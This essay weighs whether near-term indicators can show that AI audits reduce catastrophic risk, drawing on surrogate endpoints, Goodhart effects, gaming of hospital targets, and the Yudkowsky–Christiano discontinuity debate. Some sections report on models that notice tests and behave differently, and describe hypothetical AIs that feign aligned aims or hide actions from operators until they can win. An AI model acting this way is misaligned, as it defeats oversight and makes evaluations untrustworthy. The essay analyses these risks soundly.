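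Fleming and DeMets thought blood pressure was a reliable surrogate for patient outcomes when judging low-dose diuretics, a long-established type of drug. In one large study, a treatment programme that began with diuretics reduced deaths by 17 per cent among people with mildly high blood pressure, and a later trial in older people confirmed the benefit. But Fleming and DeMets warned against relying on blood pressure to judge newer drugs that lower it in a different way.

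Cholesterol had a worse record as an indicator. An analysis of 50 randomised trials of diets, hormones and drugs found that the treatments lowered cholesterol by 10 per cent on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9 per cent. However, deaths from other causes rose by 24 per cent, and total deaths rose by 1 per cent. In a later trial, the drug simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25 per cent and total deaths by 30 per cent.

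Someone who knew only that a treatment lowered cholesterol could not have predicted which of these results it would produce. Audits may differ from each other as much as those treatments do, so good results from one kind of audit would be weak evidence about the side effects of another.

### The surrogate paradox

In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves a surrogate that normally goes with better outcomes but makes the outcome worse, as happened in CAST. The usual explanation is that the treatment has harmful effects that bypass the surrogate, or that another factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome (confounding).

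An indicator can also improve without the outcome improving when it is a total across developers whose faults differ in severity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer has mostly minor faults and another has mostly dangerous ones. After a new audit law takes effect, the first fixes 20 more faults a year, while the second fixes five fewer because its engineers are busy with the auditor. The total number of faults fixed rises by 15 a year, but more of the dangerous ones go unrepaired.

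Online platforms run thousands of randomised experiments a year, which provide some of the best evidence about how often an effect changes direction between the short and the long run. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought such reversals were rare. For instance, in 95 per cent of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

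The exceptions included changes to the quality of what users see. Facebook stopped using some of its quality measures, including one for clickbait, when ranking posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, people watched less after three weeks but more after three months.

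This evidence is reassuring about ordinary product changes, but less so about audits. Sigerson and colleagues say systematic evidence is scarce, largely because long experiments are expensive. Companies also tend to end obviously bad experiments early, so they learn less about the long-run effects of harmful changes. Two months is short compared with the 17 years between the first Illinois audits and 2045. The exceptions tend to involve a visible early gain and a slow loss of quality or trust, and audits might give false reassurance in the same way.

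### The surrogate index

If one measure misses part of a treatment's effect, several together may miss less. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine short-run measures into one prediction of the long-run outcome:

surrogate index = expected long-run outcome, given the short-run measures and what was known about the person beforehand

The method needs two sets of data. The first contains short-run measures and long-run outcomes for the same people, and researchers use it to work out how much weight to give each measure. The second comes from an experiment that has run only long enough to show the treatment's effect on the short-run measures. In the simplest case, researchers multiply each short-run effect by its weight and add the results.

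Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 10. If, in past data, each extra point goes with a rise in the graduation rate of 0.3 percentage points for maths and 0.2 for reading, the predicted effect on the graduation rate is 5 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.2 = 3.5 percentage points.

For this to give the right answer, three assumptions have to hold:

- **Unconfoundedness.** The people who received the treatment are comparable with those who didn't, as they would be in a randomised trial.
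- **Surrogacy.** The treatment affects the long-run outcome only through the short-run measures. This is Prentice's first criterion.
- **Comparability.** The short-run measures predict the long-run outcome equally well in both sets of data.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues checked how early one could have predicted this figure, using weights calculated from data on 13,725 people in three other parts of California.

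| Data used | Predicted effect on employment |
|---|---|
| First quarter, combined in the index | 1.1 points |
| First three quarters, combined in the index | 4.2 points |
| First six quarters, combined in the index | 6.1 points |
| Average effect in the first six quarters, without the index | 11.7 points |
| **Actual nine-year effect** | **6.4 points** |

After six quarters, the index was close to the true nine-year effect, while assuming that the early gains would last gave nearly twice that effect. But the researchers already knew the nine-year result when they judged six quarters to be enough. Someone working in 1990 would have seen the prediction rise each quarter without knowing when to trust it.

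The estimate also depended heavily on the assumptions, which Athey and colleagues could test against the nine-year data. With six quarters of data, they found no clear sign that the programme had effects the index missed. The comparability assumption failed, though the difference was only about one percentage point. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters were consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

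The index was less accurate for another American job-training programme, Job Corps, which served disadvantaged young people. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) reports that the standard method substantially underestimated the programme's effect on employment and earnings in the fourth year. Participants worked less at first because they were in training, so early employment made the programme look worse than it was. Riverside had encouraged people to take any job, which may be why early employment predicted later results better there.

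Athey and colleagues hope researchers will build a library of indexes that have worked in several studies. The Job Corps result suggests that the library would need separate entries even for programmes that sound alike.

### When audits fix faults but raise the risk

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of U is 8.0 per cent without legally required audits. The audits change it in three ways:

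- Developers fix more faults, which lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points.
- Clean audit reports reassure people too much, which raises it by 0.5 points. Legislators might reject a stricter law, for example, or companies might give AI systems more control.
- Safety researchers spend time on paperwork instead of testing models, which raises it by 0.3 points.

The risk rises to 8.3 per cent, even though more faults are fixed and the restriction question could easily resolve yes. The audit claim would be false even without the two harmful effects, because it requires the risk to fall by a tenth of 8.0, or 0.8 points, and fixing faults lowers it by only 0.5.

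The calculation that raises the claim's probability to 0.60 after a yes allows for this only if whoever chose the likelihoods thought of it. The 0.20 chance of a yes when the claim is false is an average over all the ways it could be false. Suppose those include a 0.10 chance that audits raise the risk, and that in that case developers restrict models as often as they would if the claim were true.

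| | Before | Chance of a yes | After a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audit claim is true | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Audits make little difference | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Audits raise the risk | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

A yes to the restriction question makes it more likely that audits help, and also more likely that they do harm. Audits are four times as likely to help as to do harm, both before and after the answer is known. The answer shows whether audits change what developers do, but not whether the overall effect is good.

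Under the foundation's rule, putting more effort into audits after a yes has an expected gain of 1.0 unit. This assumes that a mistaken campaign loses 11 units regardless of how the claim is false. If campaigning for audits that raise the risk would lose more than about 18 units, expanding after a yes would be a mistake.

A better test needs at least one question about effects that bypass the indicator. The foundation could ask whether, by the end of 2030, at least two audited developers will drop another safety measure and cite a clean audit as a reason. Suppose this has a 0.50 chance if audits raise the risk and a 0.10 chance otherwise, whatever the answer to the restriction question. If both questions resolve yes, the probability of the audit claim falls from 0.60 to 0.38, and the probability that audits raise the risk rises to 0.47. Other questions could track how many safety researchers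 move to compliance work, or whether legislators mention audits when voting against stricter rules.

Nobody can list every side effect, but people can estimate how large the missing ones might be. Athey and colleagues use this approach to put limits on a treatment's effect when surrogacy may not hold. Suppose someone thinks that fixing the faults lowers the risk by 1.5 points and that everything else changes it by at most 0.5 points in either direction. The total reduction is then between 1.0 and 2.0 points, and the audit claim is true anywhere in that range. If fixing the faults lowers the risk by only 1.0 point, the range is 0.5 to 1.5, and the claim could be true or false.

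### No past catastrophes to learn from

The analogy with medicine fails on validation. Doctors learned that cholesterol was an unreliable surrogate because 50 trials had counted deaths, and within two years of starting, CAST showed that the heart drugs were harmful. No AI catastrophe of the kind in U has happened, so nobody can compare the faults that developers fixed with the catastrophes that followed. There are also no data for estimating the weights in a surrogate index, so anyone who built one for AI audits would have to choose them by judgement, as people who create Metaculus's indexes often do.

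Experiments would only partly help. A regulator that randomly gave some developers more thorough audits could measure how many more faults those developers fixed, but the link between those faults and U would still be a guess.

Audits in other industries could provide some evidence about that link. Researchers could check whether airlines that fixed more problems because of tougher inspections later had fewer accidents, or whether stricter financial audits prevented bank failures. Nuclear safety may be a closer match because its worst accidents are severe. But those accidents are rare, so a study would probably have to count near misses, which are themselves a surrogate.

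Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that a surrogate works only among experiments of the same kind. For example, an index based on changes to notifications could be very misleading about changes to ranking. One way to judge whether two interventions are similar enough is to ask whether they work through the same mechanisms. By that test, financial audits could be a good guide to false reassurance from AI audits, because investors also rely on an auditor's approval, but a poor guide to whether auditors can find dangerous faults in an AI system.

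Bad results can mislead in the same way. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that doctors generalised too far from CAST. Most patients in that trial had recently had a heart attack, and few had received treatment to restore blood flow to the heart. Guidelines nevertheless extended the warning to related drugs and other heart conditions without data on them. If audits failed in banking, that would be similarly weak evidence that AI audits fail.

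Evidence from another industry should therefore count for less than the same evidence about AI. Suppose a study of aviation would favour the audit claim by 4 to 1 if its findings applied to AI. That would raise the claim's probability from 0.40 to 0.73. If there is only a 0.25 chance that the findings apply, and the study is otherwise irrelevant, the probability rises to about 0.48.

Smaller AI harms are closer to the subject. Incidents near the much lower threshold in the Illinois law could become common enough to count. If tougher audits reduced them, that would be better evidence than the number of faults fixed. But audits may also reveal incidents that developers would otherwise have kept quiet, so the count could rise while the harm falls. And the faults behind a billion-dollar fraud may have little in common with those that could kill a tenth of humanity. Audits could then prevent many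 small disasters without changing the probability of U.

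## When organisations aim at the indicator

The number of faults a developer reports fixing could easily change once legislators use it to judge the developer, whereas a patient's irregular heartbeats aren't affected by doctors using them to judge a drug. The same problem affects anyone in AI policy whose success other people measure. A research group may use the number of papers it produces to win its next grant, a campaigner may do the same with the number of bills passed, and a regulator may use the number of audits completed to defend its budget.

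The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a *Goodhart effect* occurs when optimising a measure causes its relationship to the goal to collapse, and they describe four variants. Documented cases among AI safety and policy organisations are scarce, so the AI examples below are arguments about what could go wrong.

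### Four ways that pressure breaks an indicator

**Regressional Goodhart** occurs when the measure is the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest scores also picks the most favourable noise. Suppose a funder ranks research groups by papers produced, and half the variation between groups reflects the value of their work and half is luck. If a group produces 20 papers more than average, the funder should attribute only about 10 of those to the value of its work. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right amount to discount the score. Even after this correction, the funder will sometimes pick a lucky group over a better one.

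In the **extremal** case, pressure pushes the measure beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. Among developers that publish between zero and ten safety evaluations per model, those that publish more may well be more careful. But that pattern is little evidence about a developer that publishes 200, most of them minor variations that an AI system wrote in an afternoon.

In the **causal** case, someone changes the measure without changing whatever made it informative. States that pass audit laws unprompted may also enforce them well, because the same public concern leads to both. If campaigners persuade an indifferent legislature to pass a bill by dropping its enforcement funding, the count of bills passed rises by one, but enforcement doesn't follow.

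In the **adversarial** case, other people respond to the measure in pursuit of their own goals. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. If a campaign ranks AI companies by the number of pledges they sign, companies have a reason to sign vague pledges, or ones they can drop later, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

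Optimising a bad measure can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure is very far from the goal. When the gaps have a long-tailed distribution, meaning that huge ones are not especially rare, optimising the measure can harm the goal. An indicator that is occasionally wrong by a lot is therefore a greater concern for a funder than one that is often slightly wrong.

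### Staged restrictions

If legislators are considering licences for frontier models, a developer that would prefer a yearly audit has good reason to make audits look sufficient. It could hold back a minor model for 30 days and publicly name an audit finding as a reason. The restriction question would then resolve yes, even though the delay would barely affect the company.

Suppose this kind of staging raises the chance of a yes from 0.20 to 0.40 if the audit claim is false. If the claim is true, the chance stays at 0.45, because auditors who find real faults give developers real restrictions to report. The likelihood ratio of a yes is then only 0.45 / 0.40, or 1.125. These numbers, like the others in the table, are illustrative.

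| | Chance of a yes if H is true | Chance of a yes if H is false | H after a yes | H after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No staging | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Staging only if H is false | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Staging in both cases | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

In the second row, neither answer takes the foundation past either of its thresholds, 0.55 and 0.33, so the foundation would carry on as before. The question's POM on the audit claim falls from 5.3 to about 0.2 per cent.

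A foundation that doesn't suspect staging is worse off. After a yes, it would put the claim's probability at 0.60 and expand its campaign, when the right figure was 0.43. After a no, it would put the probability at 0.31 and leave, when the right figure was 0.38. Given the gains and losses it assigned to each action earlier, following its rule would lose 1.4 units on average, so it would do better not to ask. Without staging, asking was worth a gain of 0.5.

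The third row assumes that developers stage restrictions as readily when audits work as when they don't, turning a quarter of the answers that would have been no into yes. A yes is still too weak as evidence to justify expanding, but a no is as informative as before because nobody has faked it.

If staging by developers happens only when the claim is false, a yes no longer justifies a larger campaign once the foundation puts the chance of staging above about 23 per cent.

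### Targets in the English health service

Some of the best evidence on gaming comes from hospitals. From 2001 the Department of Health in England gave each public health-care organisation a yearly star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets. It published the ratings, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined what happened up to 2004.

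The reported gains were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody in England had waited more than a year for planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, between 10 and 22 per cent of patients on the waiting list had waited that long.

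There was also plenty of gaming:

- A third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. At some, the records showed a spike at eight minutes.
- Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of letting them in.
- One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

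In the studies Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations had gamed a target. Bevan and Hood couldn't say how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically checked the data, much of which came from the organisations being rated. They call this the "audit hole", and cynically suggest that a government that wants good results has little reason to look for gaming. A foundation that has spent years campaigning for audits similarly has little reason to look closely when a prediction that audits will be adopted is judged to have come true.

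In 2004–05, according to official figures, 96 per cent of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said they had been. Some of that difference could be due to faulty memory or poor record-keeping.

### Safety benchmarks and the models that take them

AI developers often report benchmark scores as evidence of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how much these scores reflect a model's general ability. They calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then measured how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

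| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Social bias in ambiguous situations | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −67% |

A negative figure means more capable models did worse. For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other. A developer could therefore raise its ETHICS or TruthfulQA score by training a larger model and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*.

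Ren and colleagues also give a real case, in which Google DeepMind reported one part of the BBQ bias test as a safety measure. That part has a 77 per cent correlation with capability, and the test's creators intended it only as a point of comparison. Ren and colleagues describe this as a mistake and don't claim that anyone meant to mislead.

Work on newer models suggests that safety scores have problems besides their link to capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model must decide whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have outscored five of the 21 models with usable results, because recognising harmless behaviour adds little to the headline score.

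The benchmarks also ranked the same models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, where it got only 4 per cent of them right. It may have done well on AgentHarm partly because it is a weak model, since failing at a harmful task counts as much as refusing it. Wang and colleagues note that the benchmarks test different things, so disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found the same pattern among safety benchmarks that share a label, and likewise does not attribute it to flaws in their design. But a developer that can choose which score to publish has a good chance of finding one that makes its model look safe.

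Organisations that aim at an indicator can also make real progress. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than one would expect from general improvements in capability.

An AI model may also behave differently because it is being tested, a problem that hospital statistics don't have. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for signs of test awareness inside six open models. In every one, a simple statistical probe of the model's internal activity could tell test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign that the model had noticed a test, so someone reading only the answers would have missed most of what the probe detected.

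Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they detect a test. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, a Microsoft Research study, found significant effects on safety that differed from model to model. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, which concluded that models that say they are being tested get inflated safety scores. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that such statements have little effect on what reasoning models do. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) may help explain the conflict, since it found that a model's ability to detect a test is only weakly related to whether it behaves differently.

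This problem has already deprived evaluators of some evidence. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's output referred so often to being tested that the results were unreliable.

Even without cheating, a company that keeps adjusting its training until a model passes a fixed set of evaluations could end up with a model that behaves well mainly in situations that resemble those evaluations. These studies don't test this argument about incentives.

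### What each defence costs

Bevan and Hood propose remedies for gaming, including surprise inspections, independent data checks and keeping organisations partly uncertain about what inspectors will measure. They expect these to reduce gaming but don't test them, so how well they would work for AI audits is also open to argument.

Using several indicators makes gaming harder only if an organisation has to game each one separately. A single staged withdrawal could settle questions about restrictions, findings and repairs at once. Every extra question also takes work to write, forecast and resolve. Bevan and Hood cite an economic model by Holmström and Milgrom in which neither a few good measures nor many poor ones prevent serious distortion.

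Keeping the indicators secret is more effective against staging, because a developer can't aim at a question it hasn't seen. The case of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered at least 215 patients, illustrates this. Statistical monitoring of deaths would have identified him in 1988, according to an analysis of historical data. But Bevan and Hood think he would probably have kept his numbers below the thresholds if he had known them.

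Secrecy conflicts with public accountability, however. Developers can't challenge a standard they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether the foundation chose its questions after learning the answers. As a compromise, Bevan and Hood suggest disclosing the process beforehand and the details afterwards. The foundation could write 20 questions, leave a dated copy with a third party, and publish the rule for drawing five of them at random in 2030. It would still lose the free forecasts of a public platform, because forecasters there need to see the questions. If the foundation instead replaced the questions every year, nobody could compare one year with the next.

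An outside resolver could decide whether an audit really held a model back, but would need money and access to the company's records. For a yes to be strong enough evidence for the foundation to expand its campaign, the resolver would have to reject about 77 per cent of staged restrictions without rejecting any real ones. Independence matters as much as skill. In the Soviet Union, officials who supervised factories were judged by the same production figures as the factories, so they often went along with false reports or even encouraged them.

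The foundation could also judge conduct instead of output. It could ask whether a developer's safety staff had the authority to stop a release and whether they ever used it, rather than counting restrictions. A funder could read a few of a group's papers closely instead of counting them all. But such judgements are slow, two judges are less likely to agree on them than on a count, and an organisation can act carefully and still achieve nothing.

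Detailed checks of a random sample cost less than checking everything. If inspectors examine one claimed restriction in four, a developer that stages three has a 58 per cent chance of being caught at least once. In the English health service, spot checks at 41 hospital organisations found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. But sampling suits hundreds of hospitals better than a few AI developers. If only two or three restrictions happen by 2030, the foundation might as well investigate them all.

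### Indicators that people are meant to push

Some indicators are meant to be targeted. If fixing dangerous faults lowers the risk of catastrophe, a measure that leads developers to fix more of them works as intended, even if they only want to look good.

The four-hour target in English emergency departments supports this reply. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) found that the target cut the time affected patients spent there by 21 minutes. It distorted medical decisions, since doctors treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital. But it also reduced mortality by 14 per cent, and an earlier version of the study found strong signs that this was due to the shorter waits rather than the extra admissions. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* instead measures deaths within a year of the visit,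 which fell from 9 to 8.7 per cent of affected patients, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

A target can attract gaming and still save thousands of lives, as the hospital target did because many hospitals met it by treating people sooner. Before making an indicator a target, it is worth asking whether the easiest way to improve it would also improve the outcome. Repairing a serious fault would probably improve both, whereas holding back a minor model for a month would improve only the indicator.

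The economists could also check their answer by counting deaths, but nobody can make a comparable check for U. For audits, it would help to use different indicators for different purposes. The foundation could publish the share of serious audit findings that each developer fixes within 90 days, and openly press companies to raise it. It would judge whether the audits were working by using other questions that the developers had not seen.

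## Whether near-term evidence bears on a sudden change in AI capabilities

Suppose developers don't game the foundation's questions, and by the end of 2030 audits are clearly making AI models safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would still see little reason to expect audits to work on the first AI system that could overpower humanity. They think safety methods developed on weaker systems will probably fail on that system. If they are right, you should expect good results beforehand whether or not a strategy works in the end, so the likelihood ratio of those results is close to 1.

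This is the *discontinuity argument*. It threatens almost every prediction the foundation might use, however well someone has written and scored it.

### The argument at full strength

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that developers can only train a system to be safe while it is too weak to kill them, because nobody would be left to correct a fatal mistake. Their training must therefore carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones, where the system has options it didn't have in training.

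Some problems may not appear in weaker systems. For example, a system has to be fairly capable before it can pretend to share its developers' aims. Yudkowsky suggests guessing that this problem falls in the middle of the order in which problems appear, so about half would first appear even later. Problems with how a system responds to a real chance of taking control might appear last, because weaker systems have no such chance.

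He also expects a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its aims. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it doesn't correct aims that match the developers' only in the situations used for training, because the system makes no mistakes there. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes. Human abilities eventually extended to Moon landings, but human desires led people to invent contraception. He thinks many safeguards could fail at about the same time because, in his account, this split came late and fast.

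In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares calls this moment the "sharp left turn". He expects AI systems to start working well in areas far beyond their training, including areas that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't, and their alignment to lag behind. In a follow-up, he argues that most current research proposals neglect the problem. He and Yudkowsky made their case to a wider audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

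Neither of them needs to claim that the problem is unsolvable. Yudkowsky thinks researchers could solve it with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he doesn't expect them to get either.

### Three claims with different consequences

The argument combines three claims, and someone could accept any one of them without the others.

- **Capabilities jump.** AI goes from manageable to overpowering so quickly that people learn almost nothing from the systems in between.
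- **Behaviour changes once a system could win.** A system that expects to be stopped behaves well, and the same system acts differently when it expects to succeed. This could happen even if capabilities rise slowly.
- **Society gets only one attempt.** The first serious failure with an overpowering system is also the last, even if progress is slow and behaviour is consistent.

The first two claims are reasons to give near-term evidence less weight. A yearly audit would come too late to warn of a jump in capabilities that happens between audits, and it would find nothing wrong with a model that behaves well only until it can win.

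The claim that there is only one critical attempt, by contrast, doesn't make earlier evidence irrelevant. MIRI accepts in its essay that people can learn a lot from weaker systems before that attempt. Having only one attempt does make a mistake worse, so the foundation would have reason to require a higher probability before relying on audits, just as its upper threshold rose from 0.55 to 0.75 when the loss from a failed campaign was larger.

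### Paul Christiano's reply and the book's critics

The best-known reply comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In a September dialogue, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debate Christiano's earlier essay on how fast AI will take off. Christiano expects the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in one year. He says that before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, someone will have a slightly worse one that is already changing the world.

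His reason is mostly economic. When a technology is worth a lot of money, many people work on it and find the easy improvements early, so it is hard for anyone to leap ahead. If a system can improve itself enormously in a day, there should have been one years earlier that could do it in a month. People would then have time to learn from systems nearly as capable as the dangerous one.

Yudkowsky replies that a small change in technology can have a huge effect. A nuclear reaction dies out if each neutron sets off an average of 0.999 further ones, but keeps growing if the average is 1.001. He also says that nobody built a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but less than a tenth of their impact.

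Christiano thinks the chimpanzee example shows little about AI, because evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will try to make every version of their AI useful. Yudkowsky answers that the example still shows that a small change to some possible mind designs can produce a very large gain in ability.

Christiano's economic argument is fairly convincing about capabilities, at least in crowded fields, but it applies less to behaviour. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators. It does nothing suspicious because it would be caught. A slightly better AI that can hide everything may act at once. The ability to hide grew smoothly, but the incentive to act changed suddenly, so studying the weaker system closely might have been falsely reassuring.

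Other critics doubt that AI systems' aims generalise so badly. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a mostly pessimistic review of the debate, also sets out the case that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It suggests that the two sides disagree partly about how much freedom AI systems will have and how closely people will supervise them. If so, near-term evidence about supervision, which audits are supposed to improve, is relevant to the debate.

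Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* criticises a central argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. His own safety plan involves controlling both what AI systems want and what options they have, well enough that people can use the systems. This matters for the claim about behaviour because developers who deny a system any good chance of winning don't need to know how it would use one. But this helps only as long as they can keep doing it, and Yudkowsky thinks a much smarter system would find options they had missed.

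### The search for a bet

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events had taken his opponents by surprise without predicting anything himself. The two then spent much of their 2021 conversations looking for a near-term event they disagreed about, which was surprisingly hard to find.

Economic growth was one candidate for a bet. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10 per cent in some year before any AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky doubted it, because he expected regulation to keep AI from affecting the economy much until the end. But Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could win the bet only once the world was ending.

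Christiano and Yudkowsky also considered the income from Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant. Christiano expected it to start below $10 million a year and then roughly double annually. Yudkowsky said he had no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two, a range so wide that it is hard to bet against him. They worried that slow adoption by programmers could make the income look smooth even if the technology improved in jumps.

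In November, Yudkowsky thought he might have found a counterexample to Christiano's view in EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from very little play. One estimate in their discussion was that it needed about a quarter as much play as its predecessor. Christiano wasn't much surprised, because he guessed that earlier years had brought fourfold and twofold improvements, and few people had been working on the problem. He said a big, valuable AI application would seriously challenge his view if it came from a clever idea in a field with few competitors.

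Christiano and Yudkowsky finally settled on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gives a chance below 8 per cent that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky's figure is more than 16 per cent. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4 per cent. They staked credibility rather than money. A gold would count as 2 to 1 evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, and no gold as only about 1.1 to 1 (0.92 / 0.84) in Christiano's.

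Google DeepMind came close in 2024, when its systems solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. According to *AI achieves silver-medal standard* (2024), people had to translate the problems into formal language before the systems could start, and the systems took up to three days on some problems. Under Christiano's terms, a silver medal wasn't evidence for either side.

AI systems achieved gold-medal scores on the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's result two days after OpenAI announced its own. Willison's post of the same title notes that both scored 35 out of 42 and failed only on problem 6, which is meant to be the hardest. Christiano had confirmed on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International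 Math Olympiad* that only a system built before the 2025 contest would count. The market resolved yes in December, and a commenter on Christiano's original post says he confirmed the result.

### What the bet settled

Yudkowsky won, although he had also thought the event unlikely. Someone who began by trusting the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky about two-thirds of the weight. Christiano later added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so changing one's view very little would also be reasonable. His 4 per cent forecast for the hardest problem held up better, since neither system solved it in 2025.

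Christiano had also written in advance that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 per cent, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to about 50 per cent. So by his own account the result was evidence for part of the discontinuity argument, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 in favour of a sudden takeoff.

But he also said a gold would be weak evidence on the main point in dispute, whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had been investing in AI that proves theorems. By 2025 the field was crowded, and two rival companies reached the same score within days of each other. That looks more like Christiano's picture of competition than like one project leaping ahead, even though it happened sooner than he expected.

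The bet was not about whether AI systems would behave differently once they could win, or whether society would get a second attempt. When it resolved, one commenter admitted losing track of which models of the world had led to the disagreement.

### How much the argument weakens the evidence

The foundation doesn't have to accept or reject the discontinuity argument outright. It can give a probability to near-term evidence being irrelevant to the audit claim. If the evidence is irrelevant, the restriction question has a 0.30 chance of a yes whether the claim is true or false. With a 50 per cent chance of irrelevance, the chance of a yes becomes

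0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.375 if the claim is true

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.25 if the claim is false

The likelihood ratio of a yes falls from 2.25 to 1.5. The table shows the results for several illustrative chances of irrelevance.

| Chance that near-term evidence is irrelevant | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Audit claim after a yes | Audit claim after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
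| 25% | 1.83 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If there is a 50 per cent chance that the question is irrelevant to the claim, neither answer moves the foundation's estimate past its thresholds of 0.55 and 0.33, so the foundation would carry on as before either way. A yes justifies expanding only if the chance of irrelevance is no more than 25 per cent. Halving the question's relevance also cuts its POM on the claim from 5.3 to 1.3 per cent, a loss of about three-quarters of the information.

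More questions help only up to a point. Suppose near-term results proved that audits work on the models available at the time, but the foundation still saw a 50 per cent chance that this evidence was irrelevant to the first overpowering system. The audit claim's probability would then be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.70. That is enough to expand under the foundation's usual rule, but not under the stricter threshold of 0.75.

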